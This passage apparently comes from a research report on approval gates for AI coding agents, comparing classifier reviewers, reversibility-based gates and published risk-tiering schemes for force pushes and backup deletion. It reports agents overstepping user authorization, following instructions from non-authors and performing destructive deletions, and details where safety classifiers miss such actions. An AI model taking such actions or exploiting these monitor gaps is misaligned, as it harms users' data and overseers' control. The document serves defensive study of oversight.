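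Another option is to run the command and look at the result before making it permanent. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests approval systems in software that can roll back a command when the reviewer blocks it. This avoids some of the guesswork about side effects, but only for changes the software can roll back. *AgentRewind* notes that its own method cannot undo calls to outside services. Deleting a cloud volume is one such call.

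### Searching for a way back

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that looks for a sequence of actions that would undo the proposed one, rather than looking for dangerous commands. If it can't find a good enough sequence, it blocks the call.

A person first writes down how each tool's effects can be reversed. An exact inverse scores up to 1. An inverse that works only under some condition keeps its score if the condition currently holds, and scores 0 otherwise. An action that makes up for the effect at some cost scores less, and irreversible actions score 0. The score of a whole sequence π is the score of its weakest step *u*:

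$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u)$$

In the main tests, POLAR blocked any call that scored below 0.80.

This design can account for the loss of a means of recovery. Suppose someone has recorded that restoring a backup reverses the deletion of a table, provided a backup exists. POLAR rebuilds its representation of the current state at every turn, so once the backup is gone, it would block the table's deletion. Whether it would have protected the backup depends on what the person recorded. If they listed "make a new backup" as the inverse of "delete the backup", POLAR would allow the backup to be deleted, even though a new backup can't restore older data. The relative reachability formula has much the same weakness.

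Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated airline, retail and telecom customer service, which involved no backups or Git repositories. They measured task completion rather than prevented harm. Average results improved in 8 of 18 combinations of model and domain. Four of the six models did better on airline tasks, but gpt-oss-120B's retail score fell from 0.455 to 0.213, possibly because POLAR blocked returns and exchanges that customers wanted.

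It is also unclear whether POLAR's search for an inverse helps. In a separate test on airline tasks, Kang and colleagues removed every usable inverse, so POLAR refused nearly all changes. The gain was 0.087, about the same as the full version's 0.080.

dcg and POLAR therefore fail in different places. dcg already has rules for real backup tools, but it applies the same rule whether one copy exists or fifty. POLAR can take the number of copies into account, but somebody would first have to describe every backup tool and test the result. POLAR's default is stricter as well, since it blocks a change for which it can't find an inverse, while dcg allows a command that matches none of its patterns.

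### A second model as reviewer

None of these methods can detect whether the user asked for the action. Anthropic and OpenAI both use a second AI model to check this and to assess how dangerous the action is.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes a two-stage classifier. The first stage gives a one-word answer and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it allows the call, the call runs; otherwise, the second stage reasons step by step about the same information and can overrule the block. More than twenty default rules guide the decision, including rules against force-pushing over history and mass deletion of cloud storage.

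The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its calls. This prevents the agent's explanations from leading the classifier to a bad decision, and it keeps out hostile instructions hidden in web pages or files. Anthropic also found that adding the explanations and results made the classifier worse at catching unauthorized actions.

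| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The 10,000 calls came from Anthropic employees' normal work. In the 52 dangerous cases, an agent's action went beyond what an employee had authorized, and the employee refused it or somebody flagged it later. The second stage removes most false alarms but also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught.

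The 17% figure is very uncertain. It corresponds to about 9 of 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Even that range assumes the 52 cases resemble the dangerous actions agents take in general. The collection excludes cases nobody noticed, and quiet deletions of backups are especially easy to overlook.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. In one case, the user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force push. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

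Better knowledge of dangerous commands would do little to prevent these misses. It would help with a different weakness: the classifier doesn't receive the results of earlier calls. If the agent has just listed the snapshots and found only one, the classifier receives the list request but not its result.

Anthropic has since filled part of this gap. It announced in August 2026 that the classifier now receives the repository's Git status before a command that could discard uncommitted work, such as `git reset --hard`, so it can check whether there is any work to lose. Git status is much less useful for a force push, because it compares the branch only with the server's state as of the last fetch. It also doesn't cover snapshots.

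Anthropic hasn't published a separate result for this change. The safety company Apollo Research tested the classifier with artificial attacks before and after a set of improvements that included more information about Git, and the share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. In another test, the classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands planted in a study of human approvers, a miss rate of 11%. Neither result can be compared directly with the 17%, because the cases were artificial.

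OpenAI uses a separate Codex agent to judge a different set of calls, requests to act outside the sandbox (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and Auto-review denied 7 of the other 720. It denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped the user's request, a figure that combines unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations.

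Auto-review caught 99.3% of synthetic cases in which hidden instructions tried to make the agent run malicious code, leak secrets or upload data. In a footnote, Trębacz and colleagues report that the figure drops to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. They explain that the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because they weren't serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. Without the number of cases in each category, readers can't calculate the catch rate for deletions alone.

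Neither company reports a rate for recovery-destroying actions alone. Anthropic's 52 cases are too few to estimate one. Even if ten of them involved backups or Git history, one more miss would change the rate by ten percentage points.

Both systems also leave some actions unreviewed. Auto-review doesn't check when an agent deletes a backup inside the sandbox. Claude Code lets the agent write and edit files in the project folder without consulting the classifier, because people can review those edits through version control. That works for files with a saved version in Git, but not for uncommitted work that the agent overwrites, or after something has erased the history.

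Consent may be easier to judge when permission is explicit. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) kept each operation the same and changed only the evidence of permission, for example by revoking a grant. Two of the eight reviewers tested, including the general model Qwen3.5-27B, judged all 160 cases correctly. Another, built to detect harmful content, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations. The best reviewers may have done so well because the cases stated permissions far more clearly than an instruction like "clean up the PR" does.

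Adding another reviewer can prevent wrong approvals, but it can also block legitimate requests. On a larger set of 1,215 access requests, Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one. When Jing and colleagues required a second model to agree, that mistake disappeared, but the second model also rejected 171 legitimate requests.

A gate can depend less on the reviewer by running the state check first. If the gate has already saved B and C on a recovery branch, a reviewer that reads too much into "clean up the PR" causes only a reversible inconvenience. If the save fails, the gate can show the user the two commits and ask about them by name, and a yes to that question is much harder to misread.

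## How often do published tiering schemes single these actions out?

Published tiering schemes rarely single out actions that destroy the means of recovery. In a sample of 15 schemes for grading agent actions, two list force push by name and none lists deleting a backup or a snapshot. Six others have rules that cover some of these actions, or closely related ones, without singling them out. None of the 15 ranks destroying a means of recovery above ordinary deletion, or gives the loss of later recovery as its reason for a ranking.

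### The sample and the coding rule

The schemes came from targeted searches of product documentation, published guidance and research papers, so they aren't a random sample. All the dated ones are from 2026. To be included, a document had to sort individual agent actions into at least three levels or classes and describe what belongs in each.

This rule leaves out some relevant work. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) grades whole agents rather than individual actions. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) uses a model to estimate whether factual statements about a command are true, but the model is instructed not to decide whether the command may run. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) lists blocked commands but doesn't rank them. The open-source program described earlier, destructive_command_guard, doesn't rank commands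 either, but it has optional rules for four backup tools. If it were added to the sample, one scheme in 16 would cover deleting backups.

The coding asked four questions of each scheme:

1. Does it list an action that destroys a means of recovery?
2. Which action?
3. Does that action get stricter treatment than deleting a similar amount of live data?
4. Does the scheme give the loss of later recovery as the reason?

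A scheme gets a "yes" on the first question only if it names a specific action, such as a force push, deleting a backup or shortening a retention period. Words like "destructive" or "irreversible" aren't enough. A scheme gets a "partly" if a broader rule covers such an action along with harmless ones, or if it lists a closely related action. The answers are based on the passages that define the levels, so an example elsewhere in a long document could change an answer. Another reader might code some of the "partly" rows differently.

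### Claude Code blocks force pushes unless the user asks for one

*Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), published on the day Anthropic released the feature, includes part of the default rule list. A rule called "Git Destructive" covers force pushing, deleting remote branches and rewriting remote history. Other rules cover mass deletion in cloud storage and the irreversible destruction of local files that existed before the session.

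According to Anthropic's configuration guide, the classifier applies its rules in this order:

1. Hard blocks stop an action whatever the user wants.
2. Soft blocks stop an action provisionally.
3. Allow rules make exceptions to soft blocks.
4. Explicit user intent lifts any soft block that remains.

Force push is a soft block, so it can go ahead if the user writes "force-push this branch". A request to "clean up the repo" isn't specific enough. The only built-in hard block is on data exfiltration, which means sending data somewhere it shouldn't go.

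Anthropic's engineering post groups force pushes with mass deletion in the cloud and sending internal data outside, because all three cause irreversible loss. This reason concerns the damage each action does directly, not how it affects the consequences of other mistakes.

Under a looser coding rule, Claude Code would count as ranking force push above ordinary deletion, because its rules let the agent delete many files in the project folder without being blocked. But the exception for local files doesn't cover irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. The rules classify actions by whether somebody can get the data back, so they treat a force push and a permanent deletion alike.

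Some deletions of live data get extra protection. Anthropic's *permission modes* says that no mode automatically approves a recognized command to delete a critical path, such as `rm -rf /` (the whole system) or `rm -rf ~` (the user's home folder), though a user can switch off the prompt for these commands in the mode that bypasses permissions. Such commands would also erase any Git history stored in those folders, but the rule depends only on the path.

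Backups don't appear in any of these descriptions. One group of rules covers actions that make a system harder to monitor or defend, and Anthropic's examples include disabling logging but not disabling backups. The cloud storage rule would probably catch an agent deleting backup files from a bucket, but it is less clear whether it would catch one deleting a database snapshot, which a cloud provider handles through a different service.

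This absence is weaker evidence than it looks, because the default list has more than twenty rules and the public descriptions quote only some of them. Any user can print the full list with `claude auto-mode defaults`. An organization can also add its own rule about backups, as a soft or hard block. It must keep the marker that inserts the defaults, because a custom list of soft blocks without that marker discards all the built-in ones, including the rule on force pushes.

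A survey like this needs dates because the rules can change, as they did for ordinary pushes. In March 2026 the defaults blocked any push directly to a repository's main branch. *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a third-party summary copied in June, still lists that block. By October, Anthropic's guide allowed pushes to any branch of the working repository except those with names, such as `production`, that suggest a push would release software. The rules blocked force pushes throughout.

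### Codex protects Git history without giving it a level

Auto-review, the reviewer in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, uses four risk levels. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead when the policy allows them. High-risk actions also need sufficient authorization from the user, and the reviewer denies critical-risk actions.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists four kinds of action that the reviewer should block: sending private data to untrusted places, probing for credentials, weakening security broadly or persistently, and taking destructive actions with a significant risk of irreversible damage. Deleting the only backup fits the last description, and disabling a backup job might fit the third, but the documentation doesn't specify a level for a force push or a deleted backup. The coding here covers only the documentation, not the exact policy,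 which is a separate file in Codex's public repository.

Codex has a stricter setting called "untrusted", under which it runs only known-safe read operations without approval. OpenAI gives "destructive Git operations" as an example of what needs approval. These probably include force pushes, but the setting also requires approval for harmless changes, so Codex counts as "partly".

Codex's default sandbox protects the means of recovery better than Codex's risk levels do. It makes the `.git` folder and everything in it read-only, even though the agent can edit the files around it. To expire the reflog and prune old commits, an agent would first have to ask to leave the sandbox. This protection applies however the agent words the command, even if nobody has listed it as dangerous.

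The same documentation treats version history as a reason to give the agent more freedom. When Codex starts in a folder under version control, it recommends a mode in which the agent can edit files without asking; otherwise, it recommends read-only mode. Claude Code's exemption for edits to project files, described earlier, also relies on version control.

### Other coding tools put Git history level with ordinary files, or below them

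OpenDev, an open-source coding agent, has the other scheme that lists force push by name. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes its five layers of protection, beginning with instructions in the agent's prompt. Those instructions class force pushing, `git reset --hard` and amending published commits as hard to reverse, and require the same confirmation for them as for deleting files. In a lower layer, the software blocks a list of dangerous patterns outright.

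*Policy-as-Code for Coding Agents* (2026), a post on an independent blog about Codex, ranks commands in the opposite order to the one the expected-loss argument would favor. Its sample rules for an organization forbid `rm` but only require a prompt for `git push` and `git reset`. A tired reviewer could therefore approve a force push that drops a month of commits, but nobody could approve deleting a temporary file with `rm`. The post's stated reason for the Git rule is that changes to remote history need review, although `git reset` changes only the local repository.

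*Names Are Not Objects* (2026) describes a system that confines coding agents an attacker may have taken over. It allows Git commands that read or stage changes and requires approval for commands that alter history or the working files, including `push`, `reset`, `rebase` and `commit`. Committing creates a point to return to and rebasing can discard some, so giving both the same level doesn't reflect their effect on recovery. A person may still reasonably want to see every change a possibly hostile agent makes.

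*L3M* (2026), a system for agents that extend their own abilities, comes closer to grading by recovery and then sets the result aside. It gives each kind of effect an undo rating, which determines its default tier:

| Undo rating | Default tier |
|---|---|
| Read-only | Jail |
| Reversible | Tame |
| The agent's own state can be restored | Feral |
| Irreversible | Wild |

Another rule lowers the tier of effects that have limits set in advance. A Git push has no undo, which would make it "wild", but the agent can push only to repositories its access token covers. The rule therefore moves it down to "tame", alongside ordinary changes to files. This limit protects everyone else's repositories, but it doesn't protect the history of a permitted repository, which may be the one the owner most needs.

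GitLab, a platform for hosting and building software, uses broader categories. Its *Agent tool governance*, which describes a beta feature, sorts tools into those that read, write or delete, with no separate category for actions that destroy the means of recovery. By default, reading tools run freely, while writing and deleting tools need approval. A tool that shortens a retention period would count as a writing tool, so it would need approval under these defaults. But if an administrator lets writing tools run freely and keeps the approval prompt only for deletion, the agent could shorten a retention period without asking anyone.

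Some coding agents don't grade actions by risk. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of eleven coding agents as of July 2026. OpenCode had neither a list of dangerous commands nor a risk classifier, and Mini-SWE-Agent's only safety controls were limits on cost and number of steps. A sample of published schemes leaves such agents out, so it probably overstates how common rules about Git history are among agents.

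### A financial-services draft has a "risk-amplifying" class

The closest parallel to a special tier comes from finance. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a September 2026 working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, proposes a standard way for banks to state what an agent may do. It sorts actions into twelve classes, A1 to A12, which run from reading data to creating other agents. Class A11, labelled "irreversible and risk-amplifying", covers changes to access and infrastructure, such as altering permissions, deploying software to production and changing branch protection.

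Branch protection is a repository setting that can forbid force pushes and branch deletions. Switching it off, like deleting a backup, may do no harm at the time but make a later mistake much worse. If the order of the classes reflects seriousness, a bank that adopted this draft would treat switching off branch protection as more serious than moving money (A9) or filing a regulatory report (A10).

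The reason is different, however. Hsu and colleagues place actions at the top of the scale if they increase what the agent can do. Removing branch protection does that because it lets the agent force-push. Deleting a backup gives the agent no new ability, but it makes anyone's mistakes harder to undo, including those of people who never use the agent.

The draft is also unclear about which class covers deleting a backup. None of the examples for the twelve classes involves deletion. One bank might classify it as an internal write (A5), which the draft labels reversible, and another as an infrastructure change (A11). The draft is meant to lead two institutions to describe the same deployment in the same way, so an explicit example would help. The label "irreversible" is similarly unclear when an agent turns off branch protection, because an administrator can quickly switch it back on and only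 what happened while it was off may be permanent.

### General guidance leaves the placement to the operator

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends three tiers based on impact and reversibility. Agents carry out low-risk, reversible actions on their own, notify an operator about medium-risk ones, and wait for approval before high-risk or irreversible ones. It doesn't assign specific actions to tiers. An engineer who thinks about what a backup is for will require approval to delete it, but one who considers only the immediate effect could let agents shorten a backup retention period on their own, since the setting is easy to change back.

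The security company Pillar Security publishes a catalogue of AI risks called SAIL, which isn't in the count because it doesn't assign risk levels. Its entry *Irreversible Agent Actions Without Rollback Path* gives an example of an agent deleting customer records that have no backup or soft delete. The missing backup makes the deletion worse, but the entry doesn't cover why the backup is missing. Pillar Security recommends adding soft delete, setting undo windows and testing rollback, all of which an agent with enough permissions could later reverse.

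Pillar Security maps this risk to an item in the list of agent risks from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance. The mapping is the company's own and doesn't show how OWASP would rank deleting a backup. The count includes no documents from OWASP, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority or the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States). The count is therefore not evidence of how governments or standards bodies treat these actions.

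### Research papers mostly grade by reversibility

*Do I Need the Cloud?* (Younesi, 2026) uses four tiers, R0 to R3, to help decide when a small model should hand a step to a larger one. R3 covers destructive or hard-to-reverse calls, such as permanently deleting a file, bulk-deleting emails or deleting a recurring calendar event. Permanent deletion skips the trash folder and so removes a means of recovery along with the file, which is why the scheme counts as "partly" singling out these actions. The tier depends on a call's arguments as well as the tool, so the scheme could distinguish deleting one snapshot from deleting thirty. Younesi describes the tiers as research annotations, and the single-step test contained no R3 action.

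Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, study what happens when a user changes a request while an agent is working on it. They divide actions into four classes:

- idempotent, which here means that the action changes nothing in the outside world
- reversible, which means that another action exactly undoes it
- compensable, which means that a follow-up can make the result acceptable at some cost
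- irreversible

Zhai and colleagues list deleting unique data that has no backup as an example of an irreversible action. The deletion's class therefore depends on whether a backup exists, and an agent that deletes the backup first changes the class of anything it later does to the data. Zhai and colleagues don't discuss this. They calculate the share of a task's tools that are idempotent or reversible, and treat that share as known before the agent starts. This works for sent emails and settled payments, which are equally permanent at every step, but not for data whose only backup is lost halfway through the task.

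Waghmare and Sufi's R0 to R4 scheme handles this dependence better. An operator who wants to lower an action's class because the system saves the earlier state must declare what the system saves, how to restore it and how long the system keeps the copy. But the paper doesn't give deleting the saved copy or shortening its retention period as an example of an action with its own class.

POLAR, the gate from Kang and colleagues that searches for a way to undo an action, also has no category for actions that destroy the means of recovery. It distinguishes five relations between an action and its reversal, and whoever describes the tools decides which one applies to deleting a backup.

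*Beyond the Black Box* (2026) uses a simpler scale, sorting 968 tools into low, medium and high risk, mostly by keywords. The high tier has only 21 tools, including ones that delete an account, send email or run shell commands. Because the scheme rates tools, not individual commands, a force push through the shell would count as high risk, and so would listing the files in a folder.

*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) puts deletion in the middle of three severity tiers, below moving money and sending out credentials. In its tests, agents followed instructions from someone other than the task's author in 45.9% of runs when the action was reversible, 34.0% when it sent something away or deleted it, and 44.8% when it involved money or credentials. The agents were not reliably more careful as the stakes rose, which suggests that a tier protects people mainly when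 separate software enforces it.

### The table and the counts

"Same" in the fifth column means the same level as deleting live data. A dash means that there was no listed action to compare.

| Scheme | Date | Levels or classes | Lists a recovery-destroying action? | Compared with deleting live data | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode (Anthropic) | March to November 2026 | Hard block, soft block, allow | Yes: force push, deleting remote branches, rewriting remote history | Same | Irreversible loss |
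| OpenDev (Bui) | March 2026 | Run, confirm, block | Yes: force push, amending published commits | Same | Hard to reverse |
| Codex (OpenAI) | Undated; Auto-review dates from April 2026 | Low, medium, high, critical | Partly: destructive Git operations | Not stated | Risk of irreversible damage |
| Sample Codex rules (*Policy-as-Code for Coding Agents*) | April 2026 | Default, prompt, forbid | Partly: every push and reset | Lower | Changes to remote history |
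| *Names Are Not Objects* | October 2026 | Allow, approve, deny | Partly: every push, reset and rebase | Not stated | Changes to history or working files |
| *L3M* | October 2026 | Jail, tame, feral, wild | Partly: every push | Same | Limits set in advance |
| GitLab | Undated | Read, write, delete | No | – | – |
| Hsu and colleagues | September 2026 | A1 to A12 | Partly: changing branch protection | No class for deletion | Risk-amplifying |
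| AWS | Undated | Autonomous, notify, approve | No | – | – |
| Younesi | 2026 | R0 to R3 | Partly: permanent file deletion | Same | Destructive or hard to reverse |
| Zhai and colleagues | 2026 | Idempotent, reversible, compensable, irreversible | No | – | – |
| Waghmare and Sufi | November 2026 | R0 to R4 | No | – | – |
| Kang and colleagues | October 2026 | Five relations to a reversal | No | – | – |
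| *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* | September 2026 | Three severity tiers | No | – | – |
| *Beyond the Black Box* | May 2026 | Low, medium, high | No | – | – |

The rows add up as follows:

| Finding | Schemes |
|---|---|
| Lists a recovery-destroying action by name | 2 of 15 |
| Has only a broader rule or a related action | 6 of 15 |
| Lists neither | 7 of 15 |
| Lists deleting a backup or snapshot | 0 of 15 |
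| Lists shortening a retention period or deleting an encryption key | 0 of 15 |
| Ranks a recovery-destroying action above deleting live data | 0 of 15 |
| Gives the loss of later recovery as the reason | 0 of 15 |

Published schemes seldom mention backups and almost never have a separate tier. Two of the fifteen schemes list force push by name. Both are among the eight that are for software development or include Git tools, and four more of those eight have a broader Git rule that would probably catch a force push.

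Even if the 15 schemes were a random sample, up to about 18% of all schemes could have a feature that none of the 15 has. But the sample probably overrepresents schemes that mention these actions, because it includes so many coding tools and papers about reversibility. A sample of customer-service or office agents would probably contain even fewer mentions.

At least four schemes give the agent more freedom because a means of recovery exists. Claude Code and Codex rely on version control, Zhai and colleagues on backups, and Waghmare and Sufi on saved copies. Of these, only Claude Code also lists an action that destroys a means of recovery. Codex protects local Git history through its sandbox. In the two papers, an action's class depends on whether a copy exists, but neither paper assigns a class to deleting that copy.

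### Possible reasons for the gap

None of these documents explains why it leaves out backups, so what follows is inference.

People may write rules in response to incidents they noticed. Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehavior includes an agent that deleted remote Git branches after misreading an instruction, and the default rules cover that action. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* links each blocked pattern to a class of past attack. If so, there would be many more rules about Git than about backups, because a colleague notices a force push within hours, while a missing backup may go unnoticed for months.

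The timing fits this explanation only loosely. The losses at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS were public by the end of April 2026, and Anthropic's guide still didn't mention backups in October. The guide does let an organization list protected infrastructure, which the agent can't change or destroy until the user names the specific change. That setting targets commands like the `terraform destroy` that removed the DataTalks.Club database and its snapshots. If the incidents influenced the setting at all, Anthropic was responding to the destruction of infrastructure, and the setting covers backups only as a side effect.

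For the research papers, a simpler explanation is that their test environments contain no backups. Younesi's longer test has 20 tools for calendars, email, files and search. Zhai and colleagues use event planning, travel and report publishing, and Kang and colleagues use customer service. Researchers will usually draw their top-tier examples from the tools in their own tests.

Some authors may also believe that "irreversible" already covers actions that destroy the means of recovery. The word does cover deleting the only backup, but it fits shortening a retention period or disabling a backup job much less well, and no scheme in the sample lists either of those actions.

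Finally, the strictest level may be meant for harm that the user has no right to accept or no way to contain. Claude Code's only hard block covers data leaving the organization, and *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* reserves its top tier for money and credentials. Waghmare and Sufi let an operator lower the class of many actions, but never of a disclosure. An owner can decide to give up the history of their own project, so designers may prefer a block that the owner can lift. This would explain why force push is a soft block in Claude Code, but not why backups are missing from the soft blocks as well as the hard one.

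## When is destroying recovery legitimate, and who should approve it?

Most commands that remove a means of recovery are probably routine. Programmers tidy their branches, companies delete old snapshots, and the law sometimes requires an organization to erase someone's data. An approval gate can't block all of these actions, and if it requires approval for every one, people will stop reading the requests. How strict the gate can be depends on how much each task needs to destroy, which is often much less than the obvious command would remove.

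### Tidying a branch

After finishing a feature, a programmer often combines a dozen small commits into one before a colleague reviews the work. The new commit doesn't build on the old ones, so the programmer has to force-push it to replace them on the server.

The branch has to stop pointing at the old commits, but the task never requires an agent to erase them by expiring the reflog and pruning. The programmer's reflog can keep the commits for its usual period, and a gate can save the old tip under another name. If nobody else has added work to the branch, the task doesn't have to destroy any means of recovery.

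### Removing a leaked password

GitHub points out that using `git revert` on a commit that contains a password doesn't remove the password, because the original commit stays in the history. The alternative is to rewrite the history, but GitHub tells users to revoke or replace the password first, and says this may be enough. In *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories*, Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues (2025) found private files that developers had removed from their histories but that were still readable in a public archive of source code. They argue that there is little point in rewriting the history once a developer has replaced the exposed keys.

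Nobody can revoke a leaked patient list. Removing it means rewriting every branch that contains the file, then dealing with clones, forks and cached pages. A colleague with an old clone can put the file back with an ordinary pull and push. The project's other files can stay, but the rewrite changes the hash of every later commit, removes signatures and breaks the record of changes in affected pull requests. The owner may also have to turn off branch protection temporarily.

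### Erasing personal data

In the UK and the EU, people can ask an organization to erase their personal data. The UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO, says in *Right to erasure* that a valid request covers backups as well as live systems. But an organization that can't overwrite a backup immediately may keep it until its scheduled replacement, if it puts the data "beyond use" in the meantime. It must also tell the person what will happen to the backup copy.

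EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), a report by the EU's board of data-protection authorities, also accepts that editing a backup isn't always advisable. An organization that doesn't edit the backup should keep a record of erasure requests and apply them again to any system it restores. Some organizations instead replace a person's details in the backup with random characters.

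Either way, the organization only has to erase one person's records. An agent that deleted a whole backup to honor one request would destroy far more than the law requires.

Regulators don't fully agree on how long a backup copy may remain. According to ODO 24's *Data deletion from backups*, the Polish authority wrote in November 2025 that organizations must delete the data from backups too and choose backup systems that make this possible. The EDPB report says authorities may need to explain what erasing "without undue delay" means for a backup.

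### Expiring old snapshots

Snapshots cost money to store, and those containing personal data can become illegal to keep, because EU law allows such data to be stored only for as long as its purpose requires. A company might keep daily snapshots for a week, weekly ones for a month and monthly ones for a year. That leaves about 23 snapshots instead of 365, though the saving is smaller if the snapshots are incremental.

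The snapshots identified earlier, such as the last working copy, should stay. A written schedule lets someone make this choice once, calmly. It is much safer for an agent to delete a snapshot as scheduled than to shorten the schedule because the bill is high.

### How common force pushes are

*Was It Never Collected, or Rewritten Away?* (Mockus, 2026) reconstructs force pushes from a public log of GitHub activity. The log records where a branch pointed before and after most pushes. If the "before" of one push doesn't match the "after" of the previous one, somebody has probably rewritten the branch. Mockus counted about 167 million such events and found at least one in 25.5% of 78 million repositories. Branches with at least one force push had 6.6 on average.

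Rapaport and colleagues compared successive archived copies of 111 million repositories and got a much lower figure, with commits disappearing from 1.1% of them. The archive visits each repository only occasionally, so it misses a branch that someone creates, rewrites and deletes between two visits. Gaps in Mockus's log can cause overcounting, but the 440,594 suspect events are less than 0.3% of the total. Mockus's count is the better guide to how often an approval gate would trigger.

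Many of the rewrites look harmless. Rapaport and colleagues found that 37.6% were on pull-request branches, where tidying is normal, and another 9.6% were on the branches of Renovate, a bot that updates software dependencies. The 11.4% on main branches deserve more suspicion because other people build on those branches.

Mockus also infers that most force pushes replace only the last few commits, because rewrites had removed only 6.5% of the commits in the log. That is plausible, but the method seems to count only the final commit of each dropped series, so the figure is little evidence of how long the series were.

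Force pushes are clearly common, but neither study separates agents from people or measures how many pushes lost work that somebody wanted.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose agents attempt 10,000 force pushes, and 20 of them would drop work that somebody needs. The table compares three gates. The error rates for the second gate are hypothetical, and those for the third are the rates Anthropic measured in March 2026 for its classifier across all kinds of tool calls.

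| Gate | Harmless pushes stopped | Dangerous pushes stopped | False alarms, as a share of all stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops every force push | 9,980 | 20 | 99.8% |
| Stops 5% of harmless and 95% of dangerous pushes | 499 | 19 | 96.3% |
| Stops 0.4% of harmless and 83% of dangerous pushes | 40 | 17 | 71% |

In general, if *b* is the share of commands that are dangerous, *a* the false-positive rate and *m* the false-negative rate, the share of alarms that are false is:

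$$\frac{a(1-b)}{a(1-b)+(1-m)\,b}$$

When *b* is tiny, even a small *a* dominates. If only 2 of the 10,000 pushes were dangerous, 96% of the third gate's alarms would be false, even though the gate would work just as well.

A false alarm is less disruptive if it doesn't reach a person. Trębacz and colleagues report that when OpenAI's reviewer denied seven Codex actions in the sample described earlier, the agent found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Under manual approval, the user would have had to answer 720 requests.

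### What people do with approval prompts

According to figures Anthropic published in August 2026, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts if one in 1,000 were dangerous. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents to them, which suggests that they read plans more critically than commands.

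Anthropic tested attention directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

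The testers stopped the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published totals give this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding a human check to the classifier would therefore have stopped only six more commands. Testers also got worse with repetition, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

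The gap may be a different size in real work. The testers had no project of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than an engineer working on a live system. But they also knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were blatant. A subtle change to a snapshot's tags would probably be harder for people to catch, and perhaps for the classifier too.

Anthropic was also testing its own product and used the result to justify making it the default. The announcement doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in this experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The announcement also omits the number of testers who reached 50 prompts, so the decline to 5% may be based on a small group.

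Anthropic's evidence from real sessions supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because a model graded the harm and people who choose manual approval may do different work.

Reviewers were more careful in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved each action separately let through 40.3% of the excessive ones. This fits the idea that people review better when questions are few and often matter, as they were here, though the participants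 and tasks also differed from Anthropic's.

Yan also tested whether people do better by setting rules in advance. They did worse, and 60% of the excessive actions went ahead. Participants chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and they usually approved the action when asked.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models the reviewer's attention as limited and finds that safety is highest when a gate escalates only some actions. The result comes from a simulation, not a study of people, but the numbers above show how it can happen. If reviewers behave like Anthropic's testers and have to review all 10,000 force pushes, they might stop 5% of the 20 dangerous ones, which is one. The second gate in the false-alarm table would send them about 518 pushes, including 19 of the 20 dangerous ones. If those reviews were spread out enough to keep reviewers at the 17% rate,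 they would stop about three of the dangerous pushes.

Developers give mixed accounts of how carefully they approve agent actions. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 76.6% of the 107 practitioners who answered the permission questions said they check requests to write, delete or gain privileges more carefully, and 23.4% said they would never let an agent delete anything. But a third said they had become less careful over time. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approve at least one kind of action without close review. The share was nearly as high, at 61%, among those who carefully review the agent's code.

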